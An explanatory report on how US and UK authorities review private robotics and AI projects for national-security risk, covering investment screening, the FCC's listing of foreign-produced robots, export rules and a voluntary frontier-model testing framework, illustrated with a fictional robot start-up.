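# Government security review of private AI and robotics projects, and what developers must disclose

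## What a security review is and who conducts it

A security review is a government's inquiry into whether a private system, its owner or a transfer of its technology endangers national security. Officials in the United States and the United Kingdom review robots and AI models that companies build with private money for the open market. They examine whether a hostile government, or someone acting for one, could use the product, the shareholding or the technical data to do harm. They may then clear the matter, clear it on conditions, or stop it.

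Product-safety certification differs from a security review. A test laboratory checks whether a robot will crush a hand or set fire to its own battery, and it mostly assumes that nobody is trying to make that happen, while a security reviewer assumes that somebody might be. The paperwork can overlap. *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that virtually every product that emits radio energy, on purpose or not, needs an equipment authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The FCC also keeps a Covered List of equipment that security officials have judged an unacceptable risk, and new models of listed equipment cannot get the authorization. A security judgement can therefore block a radio approval that a robot maker might have thought was routine.

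In procurement vetting, the government decides as a customer what to allow into its own buildings and networks. The Covered List applies to everyone else's purchases. When the FCC added foreign-produced robots to the list on July 28, 2026, it stressed in its fact sheet that the change did not affect sales to the federal government or federal use (FCC, 2026). Separate procurement rules may still stop an agency from buying such a robot.

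General AI regulation is broader than security review. In a legislative framework released in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to act on child safety, AI-enabled fraud, intellectual property licensing, workforce training and energy infrastructure, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026). A law on AI-enabled fraud, for example, would apply even if no foreign power was involved.

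### What starts a review

A review begins with an event such as an acquisition, a new product, an export or a model release. Under the published rules of the main US and British regimes, no agency reviews an AI robotics project simply because it exists. The US committee that screens foreign investment needs a transaction to review, and its British counterpart needs an acquisition. The FCC's bar takes effect when somebody seeks authorization for a new product model. Export officials become involved when technology goes to a foreigner, and patent officials when an inventor files an application. Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives no agency authority to require a licence for developing or releasing an AI model. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development, which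 is about the earliest assessment any of these regimes provides for.

A company could therefore build a humanoid robot in rented space with domestic funding and not have to make a security filing. But US export rules treat the release of controlled software or technology to a foreign person as a transfer wherever it happens, so giving even one foreign engineer access to controlled files can trigger a review before the prototype works.

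| Trigger | Who reviews | Legal basis | Is review compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of ownership | US: Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). UK: Investment Security Unit | US: section 721 of the Defense Production Act. UK: National Security and Investment Act 2021 | For some deals. Officials in both countries can also examine deals that nobody notified |
| New product | US: an interagency body and the Department of War judge the risk; the FCC applies the result | Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 | FCC authorization is compulsory for most electronic devices. The Department of War examines a given robot only if its producer applies |
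| Export or patent | US: Commerce Department, or State Department for military items; Patent and Trademark Office with defence agencies. UK: Export Control Joint Unit; Intellectual Property Office with the Ministry of Defence | US: Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Arms Export Control Act, Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. UK: Export Control Act 2002, Patents Act 1977 | Yes for exports of controlled items. Security screening of a patent application follows from filing it |
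| Model release | US: National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies. UK: AI Security Institute | US: Executive Order 14409. UK: agreement with the developer | No, on paper |

### Who does the judging

CFIUS is a committee of nine senior officials under the Treasury Secretary, and the Director of National Intelligence provides it with a threat analysis. CFIUS can negotiate conditions with the parties, but only the President can prohibit a deal. Prohibitions are rare. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) counts 347 filings in 2025 and eleven presidential prohibitions since 1990, two of which the government never enforced. Four of the eleven target companies were in semiconductors and none made robots. The number of prohibitions somewhat understates the committee's power, because parties often abandon a deal before the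 President prohibits it. In 2025 they abandoned seven deals after CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or after they refused its terms.

Notifying CFIUS is voluntary for most transactions. Companies often do it anyway because clearance largely protects a deal from later action, while an unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely. CFIUS has staff who look for unreported deals, and it can open a review on its own initiative.

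In Britain, the Investment Security Unit, part of the Cabinet Office, screens acquisitions of control in every part of the economy. In 17 sensitive areas, including advanced robotics and artificial intelligence, the acquirer must notify the government and wait for approval before completing. The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025), a consultation paper, lists these areas and proposed redrawing them as 19. British law names robotics explicitly, whereas a US robot maker has to work out whether its technology is under export control before it knows whether an investor must file.

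The FCC cannot put equipment on the Covered List on its own initiative. In July 2026 the White House convened officials from several agencies, and on July 27 they sent the FCC their finding that foreign-produced advanced robotic devices (the legal category for connected, ground-moving robots) posed an unacceptable risk. The next day the FCC (2026) announced the listing in a public notice, concluding that the statute required it. Only the Department of War, the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, can lift the bar for a given robot or class of robots, by granting a Conditional Approval.

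For its first few years, the Covered List included only equipment from named companies, such as Huawei. Since December 2025, officials have added whole categories of equipment, first drones, then consumer routers, then power inverters and robots. They now judge these products by type and place of production, regardless of who owns the factory. Officials examine a particular company's robot only if the company requests it. The request is voluntary, but a maker of foreign-produced robots that doesn't make one cannot sell new models in the United States.

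Among the triggers for a review, model release seems to be where law and practice differ most. The order directs the NSA's director to designate the most capable models as "covered frontier models" and invites their developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Alongside the NSA, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, tests AI models for security risks. A developer may decline to take part. A writer for Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

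Yet within days of the order the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, an episode that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Later in June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted entities, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts. The White House settled the details of the voluntary framework in August but did not publish them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to read it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a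 De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. That probably overstates the legal position, since no published rule penalises a refusal, but the events of June give companies reason to doubt that they could refuse without consequences.

### The parts of a robot that reviewers care about

In rough outline, a warehouse humanoid picks up a box by first measuring the scene with its sensors (cameras, depth sensors, and force gauges in the hands). AI software called a control model uses these measurements to work out where the arms and legs should go next. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the robot's circuit boards, converts each instruction into electric current. The actuators, which are the motors and gears in the joints, then move the limbs. Meanwhile, a cloud connection sends data to distant servers and brings in new software.

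Reviewers worry about sensors because a robot that can find its way around a building has, in effect, surveyed it. The officials behind the July listing wrote that the data such robots collect "could be leveraged by malign actors to surveil Americans". Firmware and the cloud connection could let someone else take control of the robot, since whoever can send it an update can change what it does. According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the officials cited specific, dated security incidents involving foreign-produced robots already in use, including a vulnerability that became known in early 2026.

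The control model consists largely of its model weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a thief can steal a robot's capabilities without taking the robot. Weights are also harder to inspect than firmware. An engineer with the source code and enough time can read firmware line by line, but nobody can rule out unwelcome behaviour by reading millions of numbers. The FCC listing counts weights as part of the robot's software, whether that software runs on board or on a remote server. Moving the control software to the cloud therefore does not necessarily take a robot outside the ban, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

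Unlike the other components, an actuator on its own records nothing and connects to nothing. Reviewers are mainly concerned with its supply, because if the only factory that makes a particular joint is abroad, whoever controls that factory can halt production of the robot. The cost of actuators also matters, since under the Covered List the foreign share of a robot's component cost helps determine whether the robot counts as foreign-produced.

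### An example company

Fernhill Robotics is a fictional US start-up that assembles a 60-kilogram humanoid robot for warehouse work. It buys the actuators abroad and trains its own control model, and a subsidiary in the United Kingdom does some of the engineering. A foreign investor has offered money for a minority stake and wants a seat on the board.

The board seat may subject the investment to CFIUS review, even though the investor would not control the company. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw (2025), a foreign investment that carries board or observer rights can come under review if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Critical technology broadly means technology under certain US export controls. *CFIUS Overview*, from the law firm Cooley, lists a board seat in a critical-technology business among the rights that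 make filing compulsory, with limited exceptions. Cooley's *CFIUS Final Rule Leverages Export Control Principles* (2020) adds the condition that the company would need US government authorization to export its technology to that kind of investor.

Fernhill's position therefore depends on how export law classifies its robot:

- If sending the technology to this investor would require a licence, the parties must file.
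- If the technology is critical but would need no licence for this investor, filing is generally voluntary, and CFIUS can still review the deal.
- If Fernhill has no critical technology, runs no critical infrastructure and holds no sensitive personal data, a minority stake with a board seat falls outside the committee's remit.

The UK subsidiary works, or may well work, in two of the 17 sensitive areas, but the duty to notify in Britain depends on how much control the investor would gain over the subsidiary. A board seat alone would not normally trigger the duty.

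Fernhill meets the new-product trigger because its humanoid communicates by radio, so each new model needs FCC authorization. The application must certify that the robot is not covered equipment. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the rule as "widely understood to target technology produced in China", but the rule can also cover robots that an American company assembles in America. Most manufactured goods delivered through 2028 count as domestic only if domestic components make up more than 65% of total component cost. If the imported actuators account for 40% of Fernhill's component cost, domestic parts cannot exceed 60%, and the robot is foreign-produced unless an exception for off-the-shelf goods applies. Fernhill would then need a Conditional Approval before it could sell the model.

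Fernhill may export sooner than it expects, because sending technical files abroad can count as an export. It sends design data to its British engineers, and if it orders actuators made to its own specification, it also sends drawings to the foreign supplier. Each transfer needs a licence if the technology is controlled for that destination. A patent application on the control method would go through a separate security screening.

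Releasing Fernhill's control model would almost certainly not involve the NSA. Models are designated as covered frontier models based on their advanced cyber capabilities, meaning roughly what they can do to other people's computers, and Fernhill's model controls a robot that moves boxes. The model's weights are still subject to review as part of the robot.

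## Which robots and AI systems are covered

The law treats Fernhill's humanoid, its British subsidiary and its control model differently because the legal definitions cover robots based on their physical form and connections, companies based on their activity, and models based on their capability. A project can raise the same security concern under all three definitions but meet only one.

### The advanced robotic device

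Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reproduces the wording that officials sent to the FCC in July 2026. It applies to a "mechanical mobile device" that meets every one of these conditions:

- It is capable of "locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation, or movement on the ground".
- The person who runs or oversees it is some way off, whether the robot follows commands, responds to sensor data or does both.
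- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kilograms), including any docking or ground station.
- It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- It has a wired or wireless connection capable of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
- It has software, on board or on a remote server, that controls its navigation, perception, data collection or remote command. Firmware and model weights both count as software.

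A robot can meet all of these conditions without containing any AI. It may only obey commands, and software that only manages data collection satisfies the last condition. This matters for automated guided vehicles, the driverless carts that follow a set route through a factory or warehouse. K&L Gates suggested in early August that such a cart might fall outside the definition, but FCC guidance issued on August 20 suggests otherwise. According to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a cart may qualify even if it follows a predefined path, because it still operates at a distance from a human.

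Tom's Hardware's *Intel asks FCC for waiver to buy foreign robots* reported that the chipmaker then requested a waiver because it feared the ban would cover its guided vehicles. The FCC granted a one-year waiver on October 22 because the ban might disrupt the supply of American chipmaking services to Intel's customers, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). Less than three months earlier, officials had justified the listing partly as a way to protect American supply chains.

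The numerical thresholds are easy to apply, but the reasons for them are unclear, and the FCC notice gives none. Any ordinary Wi-Fi or Bluetooth chip exceeds 200 kilobits per second, and replacing the radio with a cable doesn't exempt a robot. A speed threshold also suits concerns about surveillance better than concerns about hijacking, because streaming video takes a fairly fast connection but steering a robot takes very little data. An attacker could therefore take over a robot whose link is too slow to meet the definition. The weight threshold has a similar weakness, since a one-pound robot with a camera can still film a living room.

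The definition excludes connected road vehicles, vehicles that run only on rails, drones, uncrewed underwater vehicles, medical devices (including surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs), and fixed robots for industrial or medical use. Some of these exclusions avoid regulating a product twice. Drones already had their own entry on the Covered List, and a Commerce Department rule restricts connected cars with links to China or Russia.

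The FCC and Commerce rules do not fit together exactly. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that the robot definition excludes connected vehicles of any weight, while the Commerce rule covers them only up to 10,000 pounds. A heavier foreign-built driverless truck therefore seems to fall under neither rule, unless Commerce addresses commercial vehicles separately, as it has said it intends to. The FCC's vehicle exclusion does not apply to sidewalk delivery robots.

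Coverage is also unclear for robots that operate in water. Techlicious' *The US Just Banned Your Next Robot Vacuum and Lawn Mower* reads the underwater exclusion as exempting robotic pool cleaners, which is plausible, although a pool cleaner also drives along the pool floor. No exclusion applies to uncrewed surface boats. Whether they meet the movement condition depends on whether "on the ground" qualifies the whole phrase or only the word "movement".

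Meeting the definition leads to a ban only if the robot is also foreign-produced.

### The British schedules

Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act, buyers of certain companies in sensitive areas must notify the government. Regulations made in 2021 describe these companies, with one schedule for each area. The advanced robotics schedule covers companies that develop or produce advanced robots, which are broadly machines that can sense their surroundings and act with some autonomy.

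The artificial intelligence schedule defines AI broadly, as technology that enables a device or program to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data using processing meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards an objective. Much ordinary software would fit this definition, so the schedule covers only companies that research AI, or develop or produce things that use it, for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security.

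Coverage does not depend on the robot's weight, its connection speed, the origin of its parts or the quality of the AI. A three-person firm with a mediocre navigation program for robots is covered, while a firm with an outstanding model for drafting contracts may not be.

The government has tried to correct both faults. In July 2025 it proposed to drop companies that merely use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes. It also proposed to add the development of AI systems where the work creates or improves AI capabilities, speeds up computation, or results in technology that consumers cannot get. Some of the 25 responses on the AI schedule complained that the draft would still catch routine, low-risk business. The UK Government replied on March 12, 2026 with a further set of exclusions:

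- companies that use non-consumer AI systems for routine business;
- companies that use AI licensed from somebody else;
- some modifications and tests that companies carry out as part of routine deployment.

The revised schedule is meant to keep companies that create or modify AI systems in scope and remove most companies that only use them. The government also promised to reconsider which kinds of testing are relevant to national security. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the government's list of revisions doesn't include one. The government does not plan to change the advanced robotics schedule.

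None of these changes took effect in March. They need secondary legislation, which the minister responsible, Darren Jones, said he intended to lay before Parliament later in 2026. Gowling WLG's *UK National Security and Investment Act Reforms* explains that the 2021 wording applies until that legislation comes into force. Anyone closing a deal in December 2026 therefore needs to check which version is in force that day.

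The new wording would probably change little for Fernhill's subsidiary. It stays in scope if its engineers train or substantially modify the robot's control model. If the engineers only ran a model licensed from another company, the AI schedule would no longer apply, though the robotics schedule still might.

### The covered frontier model

Executive Order 14409 ties the threshold for a covered frontier model to advanced cyber capabilities, but the threshold is classified. An AI developer therefore can't check whether its model is covered the way a robot maker can by weighing its product.

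Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on White House meetings, reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A closed-source model is one whose developer does not release the weights. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk.

This wording leaves unclear whether a model that is exceptional at designing pathogens, for example, but ordinary at hacking would qualify, since the order concerns cyber capabilities while the reported framework refers to national security risks in general. It is also unclear whether the framework covers a powerful model that its developer uses internally and never sells. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which suggests that an unreleased model might never be reviewed.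 Less advanced developers appear to be outside the framework.

### Hard cases

In the table, "yes" under the American robot definition means the machine qualifies as an advanced robotic device, not that the FCC will necessarily bar it. The answers in the British column are for a company that does its work in the UK and that somebody wants to buy.

| Case | US advanced robotic device | UK robotics and AI schedules | US covered frontier model |
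|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Yes, if it weighs over 4.4 pounds with its dock | Possibly, if the maker develops its own AI | No |
| Fixed factory arm run by a powerful model | No | Probably, for the developer of the arm or its AI | Only the model, if closed and capable enough |
| Remotely driven quadruped | Yes | Probably | No |
| Firm selling only robot-control software | No | Yes, if it develops AI for advanced robots | No |
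| Openly released control model | Not by itself | Yes, for its developer | No |

**Robot vacuum.** The FCC's announcement focused on robots that walk, and the agency confirmed only afterwards that vacuums were included, as Schenck (2026) reported in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*. Sidley argues that the word "mobile" did not cover vacuums by accident, because part of the officials' evidence was a vulnerability that had exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots. K&L Gates adds that the intruder could listen through the microphones, and that the vulnerability reportedly affected as many as 7,000 robots.

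On that evidence, it is reasonable to cover vacuums, but the listing applies only to new models. Models the FCC has already authorized can stay on sale, even those with known security problems, while a better-protected successor from the same foreign factory needs a Conditional Approval. The dock rule also produces odd results, since a light vacuum can cross the weight threshold when its emptying station is counted. Lawn mowers are in the same position as vacuums. The first robots to receive Conditional Approvals, in September 2026, were Husqvarna mowers, and Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals* warns that the decision applies only to those products.

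The American definition does not cover a factory arm bolted to the floor, because the arm does not move about and the definition excludes fixed industrial robots. This is true however powerful the model running the arm is. Yet a modern arm may have cameras, a network connection and software on a distant server, and the FCC notice bases its case on "networked capabilities" that let attackers manipulate a robot's data and physical operation. An attacker who took over a fixed arm on a car assembly line could do considerable damage. The notice does not explain why it leaves such machines out.

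The same arm on a mobile base qualifies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?*. Morrison Foerster describes an arm that is nominally fixed but that workers can reposition as an edge case. Some people also feared that the separate listing for power inverters would cover the arms' controllers, since motor controllers also convert electric current. The Foundation for American Innovation thought it would not, and in August the government limited that listing to inverters that run in parallel with an electric utility.

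The frontier-model framework does not fill this gap. It could apply to the model running the arm, but only if the model were closed and strong enough to be designated, and reviewers would then examine the model, not the arm. Under Britain's announced changes, the AI schedule would no longer cover a factory that licenses the model, but it would still cover the company that built the model.

American law treats a robot that follows commands from a distance like an autonomous one. This includes a four-legged inspection robot that moves only when someone in another building uses a joystick. Officials were concerned that the wrong person could give the commands, and K&L Gates lists two incidents they cited. A 2025 report described a possible factory-installed backdoor in foreign-made quadrupeds that gave remote camera access and full control. Later that year, an exploit let an attacker take over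 a robot and scan for others nearby.

A forklift with several cameras, a cellular modem and a driver on board appears not to be covered, because it doesn't operate at a distance from its operator, although its data connection is as exposed as the quadruped's. The British position is less certain. A purely remote-controlled machine fits poorly with the idea of an advanced robot that acts with some autonomy, but most quadrupeds keep their balance and place their feet without help from the operator, and that may well be enough autonomy.

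Firms that sell only robot-control software are probably the largest gap in the American listing. The drone entry also covers eight categories of critical components, but the robot entry has no component list, and Sidley concludes that the robot entry does not cover an actuator or battery sold on its own. The same must be true of software sold on its own, since a program is not a mechanical device.

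Foreign software does not make a robot foreign-produced either. According to Sidley, coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. A company could assemble a robot in Ohio from American parts and run it on control software written and updated abroad without ever needing a Conditional Approval. The Commerce rule on connected cars, from which the robot definition borrows, does restrict software with links to China or Russia. The officials behind the robot listing were worried that someone could take control of a robot remotely, and whoever supplies its updates is well placed to do that.

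Britain's AI schedule handles this case better because it covers any firm that develops AI for advanced robots, even one that has never made a machine. But the government can review the firm only when somebody acquires control of it. A foreign company that only sells its software to British robot makers has no acquisition to notify.

If Fernhill published its control model for anyone to download, the FCC would have no device to authorize. The weights would matter under the listing only once they were used to run a robot that met the other conditions.

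The model would also fall outside the frontier-model framework, which deliberately excludes open models. According to Axios, the framework also explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. This hardly matters for a model that moves boxes, but it could matter a great deal for an open model with serious hacking ability, because its developer cannot withdraw the weights once people have copied them. The case for examining such a model before release is, if anything, stronger than for a closed model, which its developer can still switch off.

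In Britain, Fernhill's subsidiary would still be covered if it had developed the model, even though a buyer could have downloaded the weights for free. A review would still serve some purpose, because the buyer would also get the training data, the engineers and whatever model those engineers build next.

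## How agencies judge whether a system is a threat

Officials must still judge whether a project that fits one of these definitions is dangerous, and they do this in two ways. When a foreigner invests in a company, they study that particular investor and company. When the United States barred foreign-produced robots, officials judged the whole category at once and left individual makers to ask for an exemption.

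### Judging an investor

Under 31 CFR 800.102, CFIUS divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the investor's intent and ability to harm national security. Vulnerability is how far the nature of the American business leaves the country exposed. Consequence is the damage that could reasonably follow if the investor exploited the vulnerability. The committee needs credible evidence of the risk before it can impose conditions or send a deal to the President.

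Suppose Fernhill's investor is a venture fund in a friendly country, and the fund's largest backer is a robot maker owned by a rival state. Analysts would probably look at what the backer hopes to gain, whether its government can compel it to hand things over, and whether it is entitled to see whatever the fund sees. They would probably spend little time on the fund's own motives.

Fernhill is vulnerable through its control model, its update server, and the maps its robots make of customers' warehouses. The maps matter more if one of those customers stores parts for the Navy, and the control model matters less if five other companies sell models just as good.

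To judge the consequence, reviewers have to describe specific damage. A leaked control model might save the backer a year or two of research. A tampered update could stop every Fernhill robot in the country, although a board seat alone doesn't allow anyone to send one.

CFIUS publishes no formula for combining these judgements, though easy cases hardly require one. A pension fund with no troubling backer would pose little threat whatever Fernhill owned, and the state-owned robot maker would find little to exploit in a cardboard-box factory. In less clear cases, the committee can look for conditions that would make the deal acceptable, such as keeping the new director away from source code and customer maps. This would give the investor less to exploit without changing its intentions.

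British ministers assess deals using a statement that the National Security and Investment Act requires them to publish. They consider the target (what the company does and how somebody could misuse it), the acquirer (who is buying and what ties they have to hostile states or organisations) and control (how much influence the deal gives the buyer and how the buyer could use it). They expect to find a risk under all three headings when they call a deal in for assessment, but they don't rule out calling one in on fewer.

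Fernhill's subsidiary is a sensitive target because it works on advanced robots, and the acquirer raises the same concern in Britain as in the United States. The case is weakest on control, because the investor is buying a minority stake in the American parent. Its control over the subsidiary would be indirect, and the other directors could outvote it. Ministers could still call the deal in if the stake and the board seat together gave the investor material influence over the subsidiary's policy. To block the deal or attach conditions, they would then have to be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that it creates a risk to national security.

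The American and British methods would often produce the same answer. Under American rules, control matters mostly in deciding whether the committee can review a deal, while British ministers consider it again when they assess the risk. The ministers have no separate category for consequences, so they have to count the size of the possible damage as part of the risk from the target. This may make it a little easier in Britain to treat a company as sensitive without saying what would go wrong.

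### Five kinds of harm

Neither method is much use until officials say which harm they fear. Five harms come up repeatedly with robots and AI, and it helps to consider them separately because a remedy for one may not address the others.

The most familiar threat is spying through a robot's sensors. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* lists laser rangefinders, cameras, microphones and heat sensors among those that worried American officials. The harm occurs only if the data reaches somebody hostile, so a rule that keeps data in the country might help.

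The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the robot listing, argues that data rules are not enough because they do nothing to prevent remote takeover. An outsider who gained control of a robot could switch it off or use it to attack infrastructure or people. A manufacturer could also withhold updates.

Dependence on foreign supply is a risk even if a robot's security is flawless, because a government can stop exports and leave a factory or a customer's warehouse short of machines and spare parts. Robot joints rely on permanent magnets. The robotics adviser Georg Stieler, quoted in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), says China accounts for more than 90% of both the world's refining of magnet rare earths and its production of permanent magnets.

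Another threat is the transfer of valuable know-how to a rival state. This is the main worry about Fernhill's investor, and it grows as the company's technology improves. Know-how now includes training data as well as designs. A witness in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026) put China's direct annual investment in AI data at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with roughly $100 million by the US government. In some Chinese warehouses, robots work up to 17 hours a day solely to generate data.

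The last harm is misuse of a system that works as intended. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a bank's security staff or thieves trying to break into the bank, and a four-legged robot can carry medical supplies or a weapon. This risk depends little on where the maker built the system. Reviewers have to find out what the system can do, which for AI models means testing them before release.

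### The argument for barring foreign-produced robots

The determination that officials sent to the FCC in July 2026 is mostly about spying, takeover and dependence. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Connected robots collect sensitive data, and outsiders can commandeer them.
2. Relying on robots built abroad makes these cyber risks worse and lets others cut off the supply.
3. The risk comes with the place of production, whatever the nationality of the maker.
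4. The government should therefore bar the whole category, and the Department of War should exempt any robots it finds do not pose the risk.

Officials based the claim about data and takeover on a combination of features, which Morgan Lewis lists as network connectivity, high-fidelity sensors, AI and physical mobility. A laptop also has a camera, a microphone and an internet connection, but it can't move to another room or open a valve.

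According to The Decoder, officials wrote that a handful of countries increasingly dominate the manufacture of robots and of critical parts such as actuators, grippers, batteries and sensors. Some of those countries have repeatedly shown they are willing to disrupt American supply chains during political disputes. Continuing to rely on them would leave the economy subject to "the whims of foreign entities".

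The link between foreign production and cyber risk is less obvious, because badly written software is just as bad wherever it is written. Officials noted that some foreign jurisdictions prohibit companies from telling customers about security flaws. A government that learns of a flaw before the robot's owners do has time to exploit it. This seems to be the determination's best reason for considering where a manufacturer operates, since even a company with honest engineers has to obey local law.

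Officials also had military and economic reasons. They noted that ground robots and quadrupeds are becoming central to modern warfare, in both resupply and attack. According to K&L Gates, they also described advanced robotics as critical to defence, homeland security and reindustrialization. If one aim is to rebuild American industry, a rule can serve that aim even where it does little for security.

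### What the evidence supports

The determination cites the three incidents described earlier: the 2026 flaw that exposed data from household robots, the 2025 takeover exploit, and the apparent backdoor in quadrupeds. The 2026 flaw affected as many as 7,000 robots, but probably not all of them were in American homes. The K&L Gates alert places them all in American homes in one passage but in homes worldwide in another, and The Decoder also reports that the homes were worldwide.

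The other two incidents involve Unitree, the Chinese company that leads the world market for humanoids. According to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*, one is a backdoor in the firmware of the company's Go1 quadruped, which became public in March 2025. The other, a takeover exploit, prompted talk of a "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots in which each infects its neighbours. The botnet is a prediction based on a demonstrated flaw, and nobody has reported one in use.

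Robert Little, a former robotics executive, told Demaitre that independent researchers had found some Unitree models sending data to servers in China without the owner's knowledge. According to The Decoder, Unitree has stressed that its robots' data stays in the United States. The two statements might concern different models or dates, but they are hard to reconcile as general claims. Even if Unitree is right, its statement addresses only the risk of spying.

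The incidents leave little doubt that outsiders can spy through connected robots and take them over. They are weaker evidence that foreign production is the cause. Careless engineering could explain the household flaw and the takeover exploit, and perhaps also the backdoor, which officials called only potentially pre-installed. The published accounts don't describe any foreign government using one of these flaws against an American. They also don't compare foreign robots with American ones, which would be the best test of whether foreign production is to blame.

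Supporters can fairly answer that security reviewers, unlike prosecutors, must judge a threat by intent and capability, because waiting for an attack would defeat the purpose of the review. Some go further. Koetsier (2026), in *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban*, quotes Gavin Kenneally, the head of the quadruped maker Ghost Robotics, as saying that spyware on Chinese robots in the United States is "an active fact". Kenneally's company competes with Unitree. Standard Bots, an American maker of industrial robots that also strongly supports the measure, had lobbied for this kind of action. Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to prefer the researchers' findings to the companies' statements.

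### Why the bar covers allies

The most criticized claim is that the risk depends on where a robot is built, regardless of who builds it. Samuel Reeves, head of FORT Robotics, told Koetsier that the ban is too broad and needlessly hurts allies. A German company that builds robots in Germany faces the same ban as a Chinese company that builds them in China.

Parts from allied countries also count against a robot. Sidley explains that the listing uses the civilian Buy American test, which counts only American components towards domestic content. The Pentagon's purchasing rules also count components from countries that have defence trade agreements with the United States. A robot assembled in Michigan with German motors could therefore be domestic when the Army buys it and foreign when a supermarket buys it. It seems odd that a national security rule is stricter about allied parts than the military's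 own purchasing rules are.

Some of the best arguments for the listing apply only to China. Little explained the decision to go beyond particular companies by pointing to the Chinese government's authority over any company operating in China. That is a good reason to judge robots from China by their origin, but not to bar a robot from Japan. FDD (2025), a comment to the Commerce Department from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, treats allies and China quite differently. It attributes much of America's deficit in industrial robots to decades of specialization among close allies, and raises the concern that cheaper Chinese machines will displace German and Japanese suppliers. Barring German and Japanese mobile robots along with Chinese ones does not help those suppliers in the American market.

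The rule also misses some of the threats it is meant to address. The Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that it may not cover a foreign-owned company that manufactures in America. If Little is right about Beijing's authority, Beijing could still pressure a Chinese parent company to misuse the robots made in its American factory.

The rule is easier to defend if the main concern is dependence on foreign suppliers. A factory in a friendly country can still close, or that country's government can block exports in an emergency, as governments did with medical supplies in 2020. A rule naming only China would also tempt Chinese makers to move final assembly to a third country. These are reasonable points, but they don't explain why a robot with mostly allied parts should need the same individual permission as one with mostly Chinese parts.

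In practice, a company's nationality still matters when it seeks an exemption. Morrison Foerster notes that the companies granted Conditional Approval in other product categories have largely been based in the United States or allied countries, and considers an applicant that relies heavily on China very unlikely to succeed. Husqvarna, the first robot maker to win approval, is Swedish. A maker from an allied country can therefore hope for an exemption, but it still has to apply.

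Sources disagree about whether that process tests security. According to The Decoder, The Verge complains that applicants must say where they designed and built the robot and commit to producing in America, but face no security questions. Morrison Foerster says that the Department does consider whether the specific product poses a national security risk. Both may be right if officials see the place of production as the risk, since questions about place would then be security questions. In that case, an applicant's encryption would hardly matter, and a buyer could learn little from an approval about how easily somebody could break into the robot.

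Congress has considered narrower measures. Demaitre describes a November 2025 bill that would stop the federal government from buying AI-equipped humanoids from military suppliers to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The House has also targeted humanoids from foreign adversaries in its annual defence bill, according to Cleary's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). Measures like these would spare allies, but private buyers could still buy the same machines.

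### China's objection

China's commerce ministry said on July 30 that the measures are presented as non-discriminatory but "in substance they discriminate against and suppress Chinese enterprises", according to a translation in the China newsletter Sinocism (2026). The ministry called robots normal commercial goods and accused Washington of defining national security too broadly.

The ministry's charge of discrimination has some force. AP's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) puts China's share of the humanoid market at roughly 85%, so any bar on foreign humanoids falls mainly on Chinese companies. That alone doesn't prove discrimination, because a rule meant to reduce dependence would also affect the largest potential supplier most. The pattern of exemptions and the supporters' own language are better evidence, since supporters make little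 effort to present the rule as neutral. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' brief *FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026) praises the United States for pushing China out of its critical infrastructure "one bolt at a time".

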